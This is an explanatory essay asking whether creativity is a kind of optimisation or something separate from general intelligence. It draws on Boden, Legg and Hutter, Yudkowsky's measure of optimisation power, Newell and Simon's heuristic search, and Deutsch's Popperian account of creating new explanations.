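# Is creativity separate from general intelligence, or a form of optimising power?

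## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Creativity is the capacity to produce things that are new and valuable, such as a theorem, a melody or a machine. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it relates to intelligence. Some think there is no separate creative faculty. In their view, a creative act is a successful search for something the searcher wanted, and it seems special only to an onlooker who would not have looked in the same place. Others think the deepest new ideas change what people are looking for, or the concepts they look with, and that searching harder for a fixed goal would never have found those ideas.

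In *Lawful Creativity* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the motor car as an example of a creative idea. If someone unhitched the horses from a buggy, loaded it with fuel and set the fuel alight, anyone would expect the buggy to burn. An engineer who had never heard of an engine would have put "vehicles that are on fire" near the bottom of any list of designs to try. Yudkowsky proposes that a creative idea is high in a person's preference ordering (the ranking of outcomes from worse to better) but low in their search ordering (the order in which they would consider the possibilities). The engine changed the means of travel but not the purpose of a vehicle, which is to carry people somewhere. The example is a thought experiment about an imagined engineer, not a history of the real engine, which existed before cars did.

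David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computation, would probably describe the engine's invention differently. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he agrees that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but denies that the search has a predetermined objective, because people create their objectives along the way and keep revising them. Deutsch does not discuss engines there, but his view suggests that much of the creative work came before anyone could rank an engine-powered carriage above a horse-drawn one. Somebody had to guess an explanation of how a confined explosion could do useful work, and somebody had to start wanting things from a vehicle that horse breeders had never tried to supply.

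Did the inventors hit an old target or make a new one? With the engine, it is fairly easy to believe in an old target, because people wanted to travel both before and after it was invented. It is harder when people can state the old target only afterwards, and only in terms so broad ("understand the world", "make good music") that almost any success would count as hitting it. Much of the dispute is about cases like these.

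### What counts as creative

Psychologists so commonly define creativity as novelty plus value that this is called the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The definition applies first to products, including ideas in someone's head, and a person or process is creative to the extent that it produces creative things. Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. In one sample of published psychology studies of creativity, only 38% defined the term. A common substitute for a definition is to have people draw or write something and ask a panel of experts how creative the results are.

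The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes psychologically creative ideas, which are new to the person who has them, from historically creative ideas, which nobody has had before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but not the reverse. Newton and Leibniz worked out the calculus independently, and whichever of them came second was still being creative in the psychological sense. Laboratory tasks mostly draw out ideas that are new, at best, to the participant, whereas arguments about scientific revolutions concern ideas that are new to everyone, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

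The requirement that a creative product be valuable is more disputed, because fraudulent accounts and ingenious murders can be creative, yet few people want to call them good. The philosopher Paisley Livingston requires only that the product work as a means to its intended end. Berys Gaut requires that it be good of its kind, as a method of torture might be. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think even these requirements are too demanding. They would still call an elaborate torture device creative if it killed its victims at once and so failed to do what its maker wanted.

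That example matters to the main question because optimising means steering outcomes towards a target, so any account of creativity as optimisation depends on the value condition. If Hills and Bird are right, a thing can be creative and miss its target altogether, which makes creativity and optimisation different concepts whatever experiments find. Most psychologists keep the condition, but by value they mean only that a thing is useful, effective or fit for the task, not that it is morally good.

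Boden adds that a creative product must be surprising. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) tie surprise to value by defining surprise as the change in an idea's judged usefulness from before anyone tries it to after its consequences have played out. Putting a fire inside a carriage would presumably have been judged almost useless at first and very useful later. This surprise depends on who is judging, so the same design might surprise a coachman but seem routine to someone who already built engines for pumps. Yudkowsky's search ordering also depends on who is judging.

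Several philosophers also argue that creativity requires an agent. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but Gaut denies that it is creative, because nobody made it. In recent work, Boden is willing to call evolutionary processes creative. Psychologists who use the standard definition mostly do not discuss whether an agent is needed.

### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden sorts creative processes into three kinds, and researchers still use her scheme. One of these, combining, puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Pegasus is a horse with wings, and Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) divides combining into association, analogy and blending. Association connects distant things through a chain of links, such as Einstein to violin to Mozart. Analogy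 applies the structure of one relationship to another, as in "the immune system is to the body as national defence is to the nation". Blending fuses two ideas into a third with properties of its own, such as the cyborg, which is both organism and machine.

Exploring happens inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of ideas or works that a given body of rules and concepts allows. Chess, English grammar and jazz melody each have one. Her example is Charles Dickens, who described Scrooge with a long string of adjectives before the noun. Readers may find the result unexpected, but nobody would have called it impossible, because English had always allowed it.

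Transforming changes the rules of the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Arnold Schoenberg wrote atonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in its home key. Nikolai Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines, and got geometries that Euclid's system forbids. August Kekulé gave up the assumption that a molecule must be an open chain and arrived at the ring structure of benzene. People who think creativity goes beyond optimisation usually have this kind of creativity in mind.

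The three categories may not be firm, because an idea's category depends on which rules one writes down. A car is a combination of carriage and fire. It is also a transformation if the rules of carriage-building included "no fire on board". If the only rules are the laws of physics, the inventors were exploring, because the engine broke none of them. Kekulé's ring is ambiguous in the same way, since chemists of the day had ruled it out but carbon had been forming rings all along.

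### Two meanings of intelligence

"General intelligence" is ambiguous too, and here the ambiguity does real damage, because people quote findings about one meaning in arguments about the other.

Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean g, a statistical factor that captures how people who do well on one sort of mental test, such as reasoning, tend to do well on others, such as vocabulary or spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced g, and researchers can estimate a person's g from their scores on a range of tasks, such as those in a standard IQ test. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that a popular way to reconcile g with the variety of talents is a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. Someone might then have a high g and also an unusually good musical sense. Creativity could be one of these specialised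 abilities, drawing on g but still varying somewhat independently of it.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, wanted a meaning that would also fit machines and animals. They went through definitions that psychologists had given, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

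Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate (with some technical limits on the rewards). V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an agent that fails in simple environments cannot easily make up for it in complex ones. No general procedure can compute K, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a usable test of it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes the Legg and Hutter definition among those it compares.

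A program can be intelligent in one of these senses and not the other. Legg and Hutter point out that one built from special routines for number sequences and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. The g factor also describes how people differ from one another, so finding it requires a population, while the Legg and Hutter measure applies to a single agent without any comparison. Yudkowsky, who prefers something close to their definition, mocks the alternative in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) by imagining the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane to score well on a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons.

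Whether creativity can be separate from general intelligence depends largely on which meaning of intelligence we use. Legg and Hutter expect creativity, suitably defined, to make a significant difference to how well an agent adapts to challenging environments. But their measure already counts anything that helps an agent reach its goals, so under their definition creativity can be part of general intelligence or contribute to it, but can hardly be an alternative to it. Under the psychologist's definition, the question is still open. If scores on creativity tests track IQ only weakly, that is evidence about how creativity relates to g, but much weaker evidence about how it relates to the ability to achieve goals.

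### What "separable" could mean

The question of whether creativity is separate from intelligence, or from optimisation, combines at least four questions, and we have no reason to expect the same answer to all of them.

*Is creativity a different concept from optimisation?* The question is whether a full account of how well someone hits their targets would leave out part of what people mean by "creative". In one respect it clearly would, because a pupil who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula hits a narrow target every time, and nobody calls that creative. Yudkowsky allows for this by including the search ordering as well as the preference ordering in his proposal. It remains open whether the account leaves out anything besides where people would have looked. The answer has to come mainly from argument, because an experiment already presupposes some definition of what it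 measures.

*Does creativity use a different mental process?* Creativity and general intelligence could be different concepts and still depend on the same process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides creative work into preparation, generating ideas, insight, evaluation and putting the idea into concrete form, and notes that only generation and insight have ever seemed beyond scientific explanation. A special process, if there is one, should appear there. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich has called the search for a single creativity mechanism in the brain a wild goose chase, but a process could be distinctive without being confined to one place in the brain.

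*Do people or systems have one without the other?* Psychologists usually study this by correlating test scores. Even if the scores separated cleanly, they would not show whether creativity and intelligence are different processes, because people also differ in knowledge and motivation. Gaut argues that creativity is a disposition, so someone who could have original ideas but never bothers to, given every chance, is not a creative person. On this view, two people with identical mental abilities could differ in creativity because only one of them cares to use those abilities.

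*Can search within a fixed system produce a paradigm shift?* The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm shift" to mean the replacement of a science's basic concepts, methods and standards. The question is about what a procedure can achieve, whoever or whatever carries it out. The answer depends heavily on what stays fixed. A search might keep its objective (the criterion by which it scores candidates) and still revise its concepts or rules, so evidence that fixed concepts limit a search does not show that a fixed objective does.

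Creativity could be a form of optimisation and still be separate from general intelligence. Natural selection is the obvious candidate. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky measures a process's optimisation power by how small a target it hits in the space of possible outcomes, ranked by its own preferences, and reserves "intelligence" for doing this efficiently. Natural selection has hit some extremely small targets, such as the rabbit and the butterfly, but it took billions of years and whole ecosystems to do so, and Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards. If evolution is creative, as Boden says, it is an example of creativity that optimises without general intelligence.

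Deutsch is among the firmest opponents of the idea that creativity is optimisation towards a fixed goal, and also among the people least willing to separate creativity from general intelligence. In a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, Deutsch calls creativity the defining attribute of an intelligent being.

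## The argument that creativity is optimisation

The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon gave an early version of this argument in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), a RAND Corporation report. They had been writing computer programs that solved problems, and they proposed that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving. Liu (1996), a design researcher, lists the conditions they thought made it special: the result is novel and valuable for the thinker or the culture, the thinking is unconventional, the work takes high motivation and persistence, and the problem is vague at first, so part of the work is to formulate it.

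None of these conditions requires a separate creative faculty. Someone could meet all of them with the same mental operations they use to solve a crossword, if they worked on a vaguer problem for longer and tried things that other people would not.

Newell and Simon called those operations heuristic search. The searcher starts with a representation of the problem, a goal and a set of possible actions, which together define a problem space. A chess player has the position, the aim of winning and the legal moves. The player imagines a move and the position that would follow, then goes back and tries another if that position looks bad. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, determine which moves to try first. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, explains that Newell and Simon held themselves to an unusually strict standard of evidence, requiring an explanation of how people solve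 a problem to be a program that could solve it too.

Their Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. BACON, a later program that Simon and three colleagues described in a 1987 book, searched for laws in numerical data. For example, when two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. With rules like this and suitable measurements, it rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun.

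In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argues that science needs no separate theory of discovery, because scientists search for solutions in the same general way as chess players, architects and doctors making a diagnosis. He claims that what people call insight is just recognition, and that words like "creativity" and "genius" can either be dropped or defined in ordinary terms.

Simon applied the theory to his own career. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. Simon noticed that these fractions fit the formula 1/(i(i+1)), where i is the number of times a word occurs, and looked for a mechanism that would produce them. He pictured a cascade of pools, each gaining water from the pool above and losing it to the pool below. He then worked backwards from the condition that each pool's water level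 stays constant, and found that a word's chance of coming next must be proportional to how often it has already appeared. Simon thought there was nothing magical about this process, though he admitted he could not say where the idea of the cascade had come from.

### How small a target

In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky asked how far a thinker's results differ from what chance would have produced, mostly leaving aside what goes on inside the thinker.

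His measure of optimisation power requires the agent's preference ordering and some way of counting the possible outcomes. For an outcome x,

OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent gets its second favourite. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so even very unlikely outcomes have manageable scores. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, so such a play would score more than 40 bits.

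Evolution hits its small targets by trying out designs, which is wasteful, whereas a biologist can rule out whole classes of designs without building any. Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, because time, memory, money and training contribute differently to different tasks. He would rather ask how performance changes as each of them varies. Yudkowsky's ratio probably works better as a rule for comparing two agents (the same result from fewer resources shows more intelligence) than as a number anyone could calculate.

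Yudkowsky also requires an intelligent agent to work across many domains, so he defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of moves per second but could not respond to anything outside the game. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. The honeycomb dam is also a fairly good example of what Boden calls combining, so Yudkowsky's definition seems to include at least one kind of creativity.

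### Predicting the win without the moves

People often think of creativity as unpredictable. That can seem to conflict with calling it optimisation, because a process with a fixed aim sounds predictable at every step.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects when he believes that Kasparov plays better chess than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for either man. But he still predicts that Kasparov will win the game, and that prediction could turn out false. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether his friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, because he knows where his friend wants to go and trusts his friend to know the way.

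Yudkowsky then imagines playing chess against a computer that picks its moves at random, with exactly the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves in that position. On every turn, his forecast for this machine is the same as his forecast for Kasparov. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the machine.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each of a hundred positions Yudkowsky gives a 2% chance that Kasparov will sacrifice his queen. If the forecasts are well calibrated, Kasparov does it about twice, in positions where the sacrifice wins. The machine also does it about twice, but in random positions, and it usually loses a queen for nothing. The forecasts fit both players equally well because Yudkowsky cannot tell where the sacrifice wins. The machine also plays worse than Yudkowsky, because he would always choose the best move he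 could see and the machine chooses it only some of the time.

So an unlikely move should worry the opponent more if Kasparov made it, but cheer them up if the machine did. Yudkowsky takes this to be the difference between creative unpredictability and noise, since a creative agent's result is predictable even when its steps are hard to predict.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that people can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without being able to predict its path, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that predicting a win for Kasparov requires different knowledge. Someone who knew how likely the ball was to bounce each way off each bumper could work out that it would reach the bottom. Knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each move is not enough to predict that he will win, because a machine that picks moves at random with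 the same probabilities loses. One also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

A thermostat is a better counterexample. Its owner can predict that the room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, and the device does adjust its actions to get that result. So this kind of predictability is a sign of goal-seeking in general, and much goal-seeking is not creative. Yudkowsky needs a further criterion to pick out the creative cases, and he uses the search ordering.

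### Surprise that pays off

Yudkowsky calls an idea a creative surprise if it is valuable but ranks low in the search ordering. He measures how low it ranks using the principle from information theory that an efficient code gives longer descriptions to less expected things.

Suppose the engineer who has never heard of engines designs such a code for effective vehicles. Horses get a short symbol because they turn up in nearly every good design, and flammable liquid gets a long one. The engineer is also 99.99% sure that a good vehicle is not on fire, so designs that involve fire share the remaining 0.01% of the probability. Describing one takes an extra log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds up to a 14-bit prefix. Describing a design without fire takes only about 0.00014 extra bits. If the engineer tried designs in order of how promising they seemed, thousands could come before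 the motor car just because it involves fire.

The car counts as creative because the description was long and the vehicle was also very good at carrying people. Those 13 bits alone would not be enough. A quantum event with odds of a million to one carries about 20 bits of surprise, as does any particular run of twenty coin flips, but neither seems inventive. If the buggy had simply exploded, experienced engineers would have rejected it and gone back to horses.

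The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached a similar definition in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012). He adapts the tests that American patent examiners apply to inventions, and defines creativity as novelty, utility and surprise multiplied together, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. With marks out of 1, an exploding buggy might get 0.9 for novelty, 0.9 for surprise and 0 for utility. Averaging these marks would give 0.6, but multiplying them gives 0. Simonton treats novelty and surprise as separate factors and Yudkowsky does not, but neither account counts a useless surprise as creative.

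### Changing what one is trying to do

An obvious objection is that creative people change their goals, as the engineer did when he went from wanting a better horse-drawn vehicle to wanting one powered by fire. Yudkowsky agrees that people do this all the time with their local aims. In his example, he wants to use horses to pull a vehicle so that he can get to the supermarket, buy food, eat and avoid starving. He could creatively replace almost any link in this chain, by walking, driving to a restaurant, growing vegetables or even finding some way to run his body on electricity. Deciding that he preferred to starve would not be creative, because it would take no effort or intelligence.

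Yudkowsky sums this up as "No optimization without goals". The argument is that breaking a rule is an achievement only if the result is better than what most ways of breaking it would have produced, and "better" requires some criterion. So a creative act meets at least one standard, however many rules it breaks.

Yudkowsky argues that somebody applies a standard, even if nobody states it, even in modern art, which looks like a counterexample because artists have sometimes claimed to break every rule. He points out that the kind of gallery that would hang a blank canvas would turn away a pretty landscape. Readers who liked modern art fairly complained that this was a caricature, but one of them defended John Cage's silent piece *4′33″* by describing what it had taught them about listening, which is a defence based on what the piece achieves.

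Yudkowsky accepts that people sometimes change what they ultimately want, and cites the change in attitudes to slavery since the seventeenth century. He argues that if the change was progress, then not just any change would have done as well, so there must be some criterion by which the new values are better. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because it shows only that people who call a change progress are using a criterion when they look back, not that anyone had the criterion beforehand or that it guided the change. Deutsch thinks that people create such criteria as they go.

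The claim also risks becoming true by definition, since a defender can always retreat to a broader goal. A test that Yudkowsky designed for a different purpose can help here. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a jumbled sequence. One could say that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, but describing what it wanted would take as long as writing down the flips. Attributing a goal is useful only when it shortens the description of what happens or, better still, predicts it.

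By this test, the desire to travel is a useful explanation of vehicles, because it predicts that people will replace horses with engines but won't replace wheels with ornaments. "He wanted to write good music" explains much less about Schoenberg's work. Someone who knew only that could have predicted very little about his atonal pieces, and someone who also used most listeners' idea of good music at the time would have predicted tonal ones. A more detailed account of Schoenberg's own aims might explain the pieces better, but that has to be shown case by case.

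### Problems with the measure

The score from Yudkowsky's formula depends on how somebody lists the outcomes. In the earlier example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, another observer could split each of the six worse outcomes into ten slightly different versions. Then 2 of the 62 outcomes would be at least as good, and the same achievement would score nearly 5 bits instead of 2.

Yudkowsky had already allowed for weighting the outcomes instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) develops this by weighting each outcome by its default probability, which is how likely it would be if the agent did nothing. The score is −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Splitting an outcome into ten versions no longer changes the score, because the ten versions share the original probability.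 In an example from the discussion of the essay, a room left alone has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy, so a robot that tidies it exerts 11 bits of optimisation.

That solves the counting problem by making the score depend heavily on the default. One commenter argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so an agent's score can depend more on where it is than on what it can do. Someone replied in the same discussion that the default could be treated as the control group in an experiment, where you prepare the same messy room twice, put the robot in only one of them, and compare the results.

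Abram Demski raised a deeper difficulty, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. In the airport example, the natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at every junction, which is not how Yudkowsky believes his friend drives. To construct this baseline, he has to forget the friend's competence but keep the rest of his beliefs about the city, so he must already know which part of the world is the agent. Demski concludes that the measure is more useful for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

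With inventions the problem is practical, because nobody can rerun history without the inventor. Simon's word-frequency law shows how much the score depends on the choice of baseline. When he searched the literature before publishing in 1955, he found that the statistician Udny Yule had built a very similar model in 1924 to explain how species are distributed among genera. The economist D. G. Champernowne and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had both published closely related ideas in 1953. Simon's law would score many bits against a world with no mathematicians, where it would be very improbable, but very few against the actual world without Simon. Both baselines are reasonable, but they measure different things, and most people arguing about how creative somebody was do not specify which one they mean.

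Another weakness is that the formula uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the 3 scores about 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the 0 or the 4 scores higher, about 0.79 bits on average, even though its expected value is only 2.

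MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would avoid this, hoping to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information. They wanted it to vary smoothly and not depend on the arbitrary units or zero point of the agent's utilities (the numbers that express how much the agent values each outcome). It also had to be zero when expected utility stays the same and rise whenever expected utility rises, and the score for a gamble had to be the average of the scores for its possible results. They then proved that any measure with all these properties is just expected utility on some convenient scale, so it adds no new information.

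The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging. His version measures how far an action shifts the probabilities from the default, but gives credit only for the smallest shift that would have reached a result at least as good. An inventor who wrecks the workshop while building a new engine would get credit for the engine but not for the wreckage. This version satisfies the remaining conditions but no longer gives each outcome its own score.

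This problem rules out some ambitious uses of the measure, such as declaring that a symphony took more bits than a theorem. It does much less to weaken the argument's basic claim that creative results are far better, by somebody's standard, than anything the default would have been likely to produce. People can accept that claim without agreeing on how many bits a result took.

But even with an agreed baseline, a small target can be easy to hit. One early critic compared two tasks, each requiring ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two answers are right (all zeros or all ones), and a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Far more than two answers meet that requirement, so the song scores lower, even though a child could do the first task and most people cannot do the second.

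Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because people immediately see a short rule that solves it. A searcher who could only guess sequences and learn whether each was right would find the song first. In his view, how impressive something looks to humans depends in complicated ways on human shortcuts, and optimisation power is one of the simpler ingredients for explaining it. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it also means that the measure alone cannot identify creative work and that its results depend heavily on the search ordering.

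### Surprising to whom?

The search ordering depends on the observer. Readers questioned Yudkowsky about this in 2008, and one gave the extreme case of a mind that always looked in the best place first. It would find no solution creative, including its own, but would seem astonishingly creative to everyone else. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, made the same point in a joke that Liu repeats, in which we call a result creative only until its creator shows us how they got there.

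Creativity is relative to a search ordering, but that does not make it an illusion produced by ignorance. "Difficult" and "rare" also depend on a comparison, and they are still useful words. Claims about creativity should therefore specify whose ordering is meant. For historical creativity, it might be the ordering of competent people in the field just before the idea appeared. In principle, one could ask such people in advance which approaches they would try and in what order. An idea that they ranked near the bottom, and that later worked, would be a creative surprise relative to them, whatever it felt like to its inventor.

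Even with a fixed audience, Yudkowsky's definition of a creative surprise can be met by pure luck. His random chess machine will occasionally sacrifice its queen in a position where the sacrifice wins, and the move qualifies because it is excellent and nobody would have looked for it. The best reply is to distinguish a creative product from a creative agent. The machine made one brilliant move, but its average is poor because many of its other moves are terrible. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimisation power of an action as an average over its possible results, for what seems a similar reason, and a whole career can be averaged in the same way. On this reading, an agent is creative if it keeps producing valuable things that its audience would not have looked for. A single masterpiece is then weak evidence about the mind that made it, which many people will find hard to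 accept.

### From a criterion to a process

Even if every creative work meets some criterion, they may not all come from the same process. Every profitable business takes in more money than it spends, but this doesn't explain how bakeries or airlines work. Yudkowsky's own examples include minds and natural selection, which reach their targets in very different ways. The claim that creative thinking is ordinary search therefore needs evidence about thinking itself, and the best evidence in this tradition is still the work of Newell, Simon and their colleagues.

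Their programs show that heuristic search is enough to make certain discoveries, given the right heuristics and data. Simon called this only a possible explanation of how the human scientists succeeded. BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's law does not show that Kepler worked the same way. BACON's programmer already knew that distances and periods were the numbers to compare, and Kepler had no such guidance.

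Liu reports that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that the critical part of creativity is finding problems, and that in real discoveries the problem, the method and the solution are all unknown at the start. He said that, in the most important respect, the law of gravitation did not exist as a problem to solve before Newton discovered it. He also thought that the hardest parts are recognising a solution and persuading others of it, and BACON did not have to persuade anyone.

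He had observed problem-finding in a study of art students, which he described in a 1976 book. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, some of the artists treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time finding and formulating a visual problem. The study supports a distinction between two ways of working, but it doesn't show that finding a problem requires a different mental process from solving one. An artist rearranging objects until something looks interesting may well be searching too.

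Newell, Shaw and Simon anticipated the objection, writing that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". They noted that Logic Theorist did a little problem selection when it worked backwards from a theorem and generated other theorems to prove first. Liu points out that these were only subproblems of a problem the programmers had supplied. Simon (1973) argued more generally that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, so a machine would need no unknown kind of process to handle ill-structured problems. Liu largely accepts this. He divides creativity into finding the problem, finding the heuristics and finding the solution, treats each as problem solving, and says that the early programs modelled only finding the solution.

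In 1987 Simon added an account of how he found the main problem of his career. As a student in 1935, he was studying how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. His economics courses had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. Nobody was deciding that way, and he could not see how anyone could. So he began to wonder how people make decisions when they cannot calculate the best one, and he was still working on that 52 years later. He had found a new problem because his expectations did not fit an old one. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built something similar into KEKADA, a program that simulates the biochemist Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea. When a result falls outside its expectations, KEKADA starts searching for an explanation.

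This is a good answer to the claim that problem-finding is mysterious, but it only partly supports the claim that search explains problem-finding. Simon admitted that nobody had yet worked out what heuristics KEKADA would need to make his Milwaukee discovery, and Simon's professor had given him the Milwaukee project.

Ohlsson, who learned Newell and Simon's methods at Carnegie Mellon, still considers heuristic search the centrepiece of what psychologists know about solving unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete". It explains how someone moves through a problem space with a given strategy, but not where the space and the strategy come from, a question that Newell and Simon urged their field to take up in the early 1970s. Simon answered that scientists search for new representations as well as for solutions. Such a search needs a way to generate representations and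 to tell promising ones from useless ones before anybody has solved the problem with them. The cascade of pools was a new representation of the word-frequency problem, and the one step in that discovery that Simon could not explain.

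## The argument that new explanations need more than a fixed goal

Deutsch thinks that creativity consists of steps like the one Simon could not explain. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), he defines creativity as the capacity to create new explanations.

For Deutsch, an explanation accounts for what people see by describing things they mostly don't see. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning nobody can change its details without spoiling it. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* illustrates this with the seasons, which the tilt of the Earth's axis explains. One hemisphere leans towards the sun while the other leans away, so Australia must have its summer during Britain's winter. The claim that an unhappy god causes winter is easy to vary, because someone could make it fit a winter in any month by supposing the god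 was unhappy then.

This is why Deutsch does not separate creativity from general intelligence. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged, he argues that a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to think about anything that people can, would also have to create new explanations. Legg and Hutter define general intelligence by success in achieving goals. Deutsch means something different by the term, and he denies that optimising towards a fixed goal explains general intelligence in his sense.

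### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch took his account of how people create explanations from the philosopher Karl Popper. When Joe Walker asked him how this began, in the interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch recalled an essay on induction he wrote as a student. Induction is the supposed process of deriving general theories from repeated observations, such as seeing the sun rise every day and inferring that it always will. His college tutor had a vague idea that "that Popper chappy" had proved induction wrong.

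The old problem with induction is that no number of sunrises logically implies another one. Many philosophers looked for a weaker sense in which past sunrises justify predicting the next. Popper answered that knowledge does not need justifying. People guess, then look for errors in their guesses. Anyone may propose any guess, without credentials, but people should drop it if it fails criticism.

The process starts with a problem, which Deutsch defines as a conflict between ideas. For a curious person, the conflict is between their present explanation and some criterion it fails to meet. They then alter and combine existing ideas to make a new guess, and look for faults in it.

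Deutsch gave Walker an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, a novel from around 1870, when nobody knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea. A character argues that there are far more icebergs in the south than in the north, that icebergs come from glaciers, and that glaciers form on land, so there must be a continent in the south. He explains icebergs by something quite unlike an iceberg, which nobody had yet found, rather than generalising from past cases.

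Deutsch thinks people reject most theories for being bad explanations, without needing to test them. He also thinks that even when an experiment seems to refute a theory, the result needs explaining. For example, some physicists once seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was a faulty connector in their equipment.

In *The Deutsch Files III*, Naval (2024) asked Deutsch about the common view that creativity is just mixing existing ideas. Deutsch objected only to the word "just". People made skyscrapers by modifying earlier ideas, but the knowledge of how to build one did not exist when our ancestors were banging rocks together. He also contrasted explanation with evolution, which can reach a wing only through a series of animals that all survive. An engineer can suggest giving an aeroplane a one-piece tail, and a colleague can criticise the suggestion,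 without anyone building the designs in between, many of which would not fly. Yudkowsky draws much the same contrast between biologists and evolution.

### Where hypotheses come from

They disagree more about Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing one's confidence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem but objects to what he calls Bayesian epistemology, the view that people gain knowledge by raising their confidence in true theories and lowering it in false ones.

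Deutsch objects that the rule can only adjust or choose among guesses that somebody has already made. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he describes early humans learning by imitation. Someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. To copy this usefully, an onlooker has to guess what it is for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the onlooker has thought of two purposes and gives decoration an 80% chance and a water trough a 20% chance. She thinks a decorator would have a 1% chance of putting kindling in the groove and a trough-maker a 2% chance. When the man puts kindling in, Bayes' theorem changes her probabilities to 67% for decoration and 33% for a trough. He is making fire, but the theorem will never lead her to that answer because fire was not on her list.

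She could have set aside a 1% probability for "some purpose I haven't thought of". If she thinks such a purpose would make the kindling 50% likely, the 1% rises to about 30%, a strong hint that she should think again. But she had to invent the 50%, and she still can't get the idea of fire from the theorem.

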